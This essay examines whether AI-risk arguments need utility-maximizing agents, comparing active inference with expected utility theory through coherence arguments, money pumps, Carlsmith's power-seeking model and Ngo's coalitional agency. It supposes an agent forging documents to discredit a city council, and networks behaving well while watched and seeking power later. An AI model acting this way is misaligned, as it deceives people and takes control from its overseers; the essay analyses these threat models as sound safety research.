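The objection from active inference matters only if the case for AI risk depends on machines that maximize utility, and alignment researchers disagree about whether it does. At the end of 2022, LessWrong user DragonGod asked in *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers* why some researchers still treat the maximizer as the standard example of a dangerous AI. DragonGod argued that humans are intelligent and pursue goals without maximizing any fixed function, and that trained systems seem to pick up values that are active only in some contexts. DragonGod also knew of no training method that reliably produces a maximizer.

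DragonGod still considered AI an existential threat and planned to work on it. DragonGod reasoned that any system with goals has a use for power, that competition may favour systems that seek power, and that AI systems might outcompete people.

One commenter answered that a hand-written program gets its capabilities from its programmer, and a language model gets them mostly by imitating people. The commenter thought that a machine would have to choose actions for their consequences to go far beyond people, and that utility maximization captures the essence of choosing actions this way.

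Leventov, who describes himself as an independent researcher, objected that an agent can choose actions by their consequences without maximizing utility. His examples were active inference; JEPA, a design by the AI researcher Yann LeCun; and ReduNets, a kind of neural network. The commenter replied that JEPA looked like utility maximization and asked what distinction Leventov had in mind. The exchange ended with the commenter saying they had once understood active inference through an equivalence with utility maximization but were now confused.

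Both were partly right. An active inference agent with soft preferences violates the independence axiom, so it isn't an expected utility maximizer, but with very sharp preferences and good planning it acts like one. A few months later, in the discussion under his reply to Byrnes, Leventov wrote that one can recover a utility function from active inference. Whether or not the agent maximizes utility, it picks plans based on what they will lead to, which is the property that worried the commenter.

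Another commenter defended the maximizer as a theoretical tool, arguing that it has little reason to rewrite itself into something else, so researchers can hope to predict what it will do even once it can edit its own code. A broader class of agents would leave them fewer fixed properties to reason from, making prediction harder. Leventov answered that physics already provides a different limit, in which an agent predicts its surroundings so well that an observer could no longer tell the two apart. The commenter asked if he meant that every agent would eventually turn into a rock. Leventov had already called this limit "uninteresting", and it seems to offer little help in predicting what a capable agent would do before reaching it.

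### Sure losses

The main reason to expect maximizers is the coherence argument, which extends the money pump to all the axioms. If no expected utility function fits an agent's choices, someone could offer it a series of trades that it would accept but that would leave it worse off by its own standards. Very capable agents wouldn't let this happen, so they will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility, however they work internally.

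If the argument works, it applies to active inference agents too. Take the agent that prefers a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B to getting A for certain. Suppose it already has A, and each fee it pays adds 0.05 to its score, where lower is better.

1. For a fee, a trader offers to toss a weighted coin that leaves the agent with A 80% of the time and gives it B otherwise. The divergence would fall from 0.223 to 0, so the agent pays.
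2. If the coin gives it B, the trader offers to swap B back for A for a second fee. The toss is over, so the agent compares B for certain, with a divergence of 1.609, to A for certain, with a divergence of 0.223. It pays again.

However the coin lands, the agent ends up with the A it started with and has paid at least one fee for nothing.

But it falls into this trap only if it doesn't look ahead. An agent that plans by sophisticated inference would foresee that it was going to swap B back, so it would turn down the toss. It could also choose a whole plan in advance and stick to it. It would then pay one fee, keep B if the coin landed that way, and get the mix it wanted.

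The agent would rather have A once the coin has landed, but sticking to the plan means acting on it anyway. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, thinks rational agents should be able to do this sort of thing. In his answer on the LessWrong thread, he calls expected utility maximization a mistake. Every argument for it that he knows of depends on the assumption that once an agent has made an observation, it stops caring about the worlds in which the observation went differently.

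A well-known thought experiment shows why it might go on caring. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks a woman for $50. On tails, it gives her $1 million only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth almost $500,000 on average. After heads, paying gets her nothing, and she will be tempted to refuse. Garrabrant thinks agents that can inspect and modify themselves might quickly come to stick to such policies. He denies only that a rational agent must have a utility function, not that it can have one. He also doubts that machines will be like this by the time people lose control of them, if people ever do.

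### What coherence leaves open

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in 2018 that coherence doesn't imply goals, because we can always find a utility function over whole histories that fits what an agent does. For example, a robot that constantly twitches counts as a perfect maximizer of twitching, but it won't try to take over the world. So even if capable agents must be coherent, they need not pursue outcomes in the way that worries people.

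Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot takes a parcel to a shop every morning and brings the same parcel back every afternoon. One could say that the robot values a history full of journeys, but its owner will see this as a fault and repair it, and the repaired robot will be more consistent about where parcels end up.

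Defenders can also limit what counts as an outcome. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth 2024) does this for a small world in which each action has only one possible result and values concern only the state of the world at one final time. Suppose an agent can reach either A or B from each of two starting points, and it goes to A from the first and B from the second. No utility function that ranks one above the other fits both choices. Coherence therefore does constrain behavior under this restriction, though real agents may also care about what happens along the way.

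In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes the first step of the coherence argument. He reviews the theorems usually cited for it and finds that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, connects the axioms to expected utility but doesn't address losses. Wald's complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money pumps are supposed to fill the gap, but Thornley doesn't count them as theorems because they are arguments with debatable assumptions.

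Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it may well not. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. A trader might try to exploit it by getting her to swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, leaving her a dollar poorer. She can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she keeps the album, and she gives up nothing because she doesn't prefer the egg alone. Thornley proves that such an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

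Active inference agents can't use this defence, because expected free energy gives every plan a number. Any two plans can therefore be compared, which makes the agent's preferences over plans complete. Thornley's rule wouldn't help in the coin trap either. Once the agent holds B, both of its options (B less one fee, or A less two) are worse than the A it turned down, so the rule forbids both. The agent needs foresight or commitment. Thornley also points out that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness. This weakens them against an agent with preferential gaps, but not against one that scores every plan.

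The first commenters under Thornley's post were not persuaded. One called the title plainly wrong, arguing that the theorems he lists are real and bear on whether agents are coherent. The commenter also asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley said he was working on it, and has since proposed using incomplete preferences to build machines that don't resist shutdown.

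The same commenter argued that we can easily imagine an extremely powerful AI that satisfies the axioms except in one tiny matter that never comes up. No utility function would represent its preferences exactly, but it would be just as dangerous. An active inference agent with sharp preferences is much like this AI, because it differs from the maximizer only in wanting a tiny chance of B.

### Arguments that assume less

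Some arguments for AI risk do depend on maximization. In a 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that a capable enough reward maximizer could get the most reward by seizing control of whatever issues it, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking that control back. The objection from active inference has some force here, because an agent that judges its forecasts by a fixed preferred distribution over states of the world gains nothing by raising a reward number in memory. Bengio and colleagues also warn about goals that designers specify badly or that a system learns wrongly, and those dangers don't require the system to maximize anything. To avoid all these dangers, they propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

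The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built his argument out of weaker assumptions. His power-seeking model, which *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes as its framework, is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, they make and carry out plans on the basis of a model of the world, and that model covers what it would mean to gain or lose power over people. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier steps hold:

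| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems people use seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until it disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
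| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. These numbers are all disputable, but none of the steps requires a utility function. A system that plans well and pursues several goals in moderation could satisfy all of them.

Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann start from how engineers train neural networks. They argue that a network that learns to plan may come to represent goals internally, some of which may apply over long periods and in situations unlike those in training. If people reward the network for behaviour that looks good to them, and they sometimes misjudge it, the network may learn goals they didn't intend. A network that understands its own situation could then behave well while people are watching and seek power later. The argument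 depends on the network having goals that are broad in scope, but the network doesn't have to maximize them.

### The same argument for an active inference agent

Carlsmith's argument can be restated for an active inference agent:

1. The agent plans competently over long periods, and its model of the world includes people and what they might do to it.
2. People will do something that makes its preferred outcomes less likely.
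3. Of the plans available to it, one that takes power away from those people has the lowest expected free energy.
4. It can carry out that plan, and people can't undo the result.

The first premise describes what active inference researchers hope to build. The second is likely to be true of any machine that people supervise. The machine's design affects whether the third is true, and the fourth depends on its capability.

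Suppose such an agent runs a port, and its preferred distribution gives on-time cargo a probability of 0.99. There is a 30% chance that the city council will restrict the port's hours, which would make the cargo late. The agent could reduce the chance of late cargo to 1% by forging documents to discredit the council. Its divergence is 0.78 if it leaves the council alone and 0 if it forges the documents.

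The forgery also counts against the plan if the agent has a separate preference for honesty. If the preferred probability of honest behaviour is p, the divergence is ln(p/(1 − p)) higher for a plan certain to involve forgery than for one certain to avoid it. The table shows how large p has to be before the agent leaves the council alone, and compares it with a maximizer whose utility is ln P. The ambiguity term is zero in every case.

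| Preferred probability of cargo on time | Honesty preference needed, active inference | Honesty preference needed, utility maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.999999 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Active inference helps, because a somewhat weaker preference for honesty is enough to keep the agent from forging the documents. But this advantage shrinks as the preference about cargo becomes sharper. Without any preference about honesty, both agents forge the documents in both rows.

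So the third premise fails when the agent's other preferences cover what the plan would damage and are strong enough to outweigh the gain. As with a utility maximizer, a designer could also try to make the first premise false by limiting how far ahead the agent plans, or the fourth by limiting what it can reach.

DragonGod's worry about competition doesn't depend on the third premise. If companies that hand decisions to machines outcompete those that don't, people may gradually lose control without any machine planning to take it.

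### Agents made of agents

Ngo argues that AI is dangerous, but he doesn't think the utility maximizer is a good enough theory of agency. In 2025 he described expected utility maximization and active inference as the two best candidates for such a theory, meaning a single mathematical framework for understanding and influencing the world. He finds neither satisfactory and would like to combine them in a theory he calls coalitional agency, which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents.

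Ngo thinks utility maximization separates beliefs from goals too sharply. Real agents build both out of the same concepts, so when the concepts change, both change. Someone who stops believing in an immortal soul, for example, has to revise what she wants for her soul as well as what she expects to happen to it. Ngo thinks active inference handles this better because it treats goals as a kind of prediction. But he thinks it lacks a good account of how parts of an agent with conflicting goals would bargain, given that each part may have a reason to mislead the others.

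He illustrates the trouble with combining maximizers by imagining that Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible, merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted average of their utilities. The new agent gives all the cake to whoever has the higher weight. If the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets the cake, and the smallest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide whose weight is higher, but a maximizer can't prefer the toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would want to back out.

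An active inference agent whose preferred distribution gives each of them an even chance of the cake would prefer the coin toss, just as the earlier agent preferred the 80/20 mix. But once the coin has landed, both results score the same, and a tiny incentive can again sway the agent. Like the agent in the coin trap, it needs some way to commit to a plan. Ngo cites Garrabrant's case against the independence axiom for much the same reason.

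Several commenters defended the maximizer. One argued that two AIs that merge should want an arrangement in which neither could do better without making the other worse off, and that the way to get one is to maximize some weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replied that the most consistent arrangement in a marriage might be for one spouse to make every decision while taking the other's wishes into account, but the other would be foolish to agree, because nothing would make the first keep the bargain. People and countries accept some inefficiency so that nobody has to be trusted with all the power.

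Another commenter thought Ngo hadn't taken the cake example seriously enough. If Alice's utility is proportional to cake, she should accept a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and none otherwise. A merged agent could give all the cake to whichever of them is easier to supply, and both would expect to gain. Ngo accepted this but said such deals fail once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. He takes those frictions as hints that the theory is missing something, whereas maximizers treat them as messy details.

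Another commenter gave a reason to worry about maximizers that doesn't depend on coherence. If maximizers can merge more easily than other agents, they can form stronger coalitions. Humans, and machines that share human values, might then face pressure to become maximizers, either to join a winning coalition or to defend themselves against one. They might do so before they understand what their utility functions should be.

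Ngo took this seriously. He thinks agents can merge easily if others can read their goals, whether or not they maximize anything. He gives the example of companies, which are fairly easy to combine because they aim to increase shareholder value. He hopes that agents will cooperate to limit the pressure toward simpler goals, because the universe is large enough to give them a great deal to share and few agents want their own goals simplified. These are fairly speculative grounds for the optimism the commenter had asked about. If competition does favour simple goals, it could also change machines that started out with the many moderate preferences that active inference researchers recommend.
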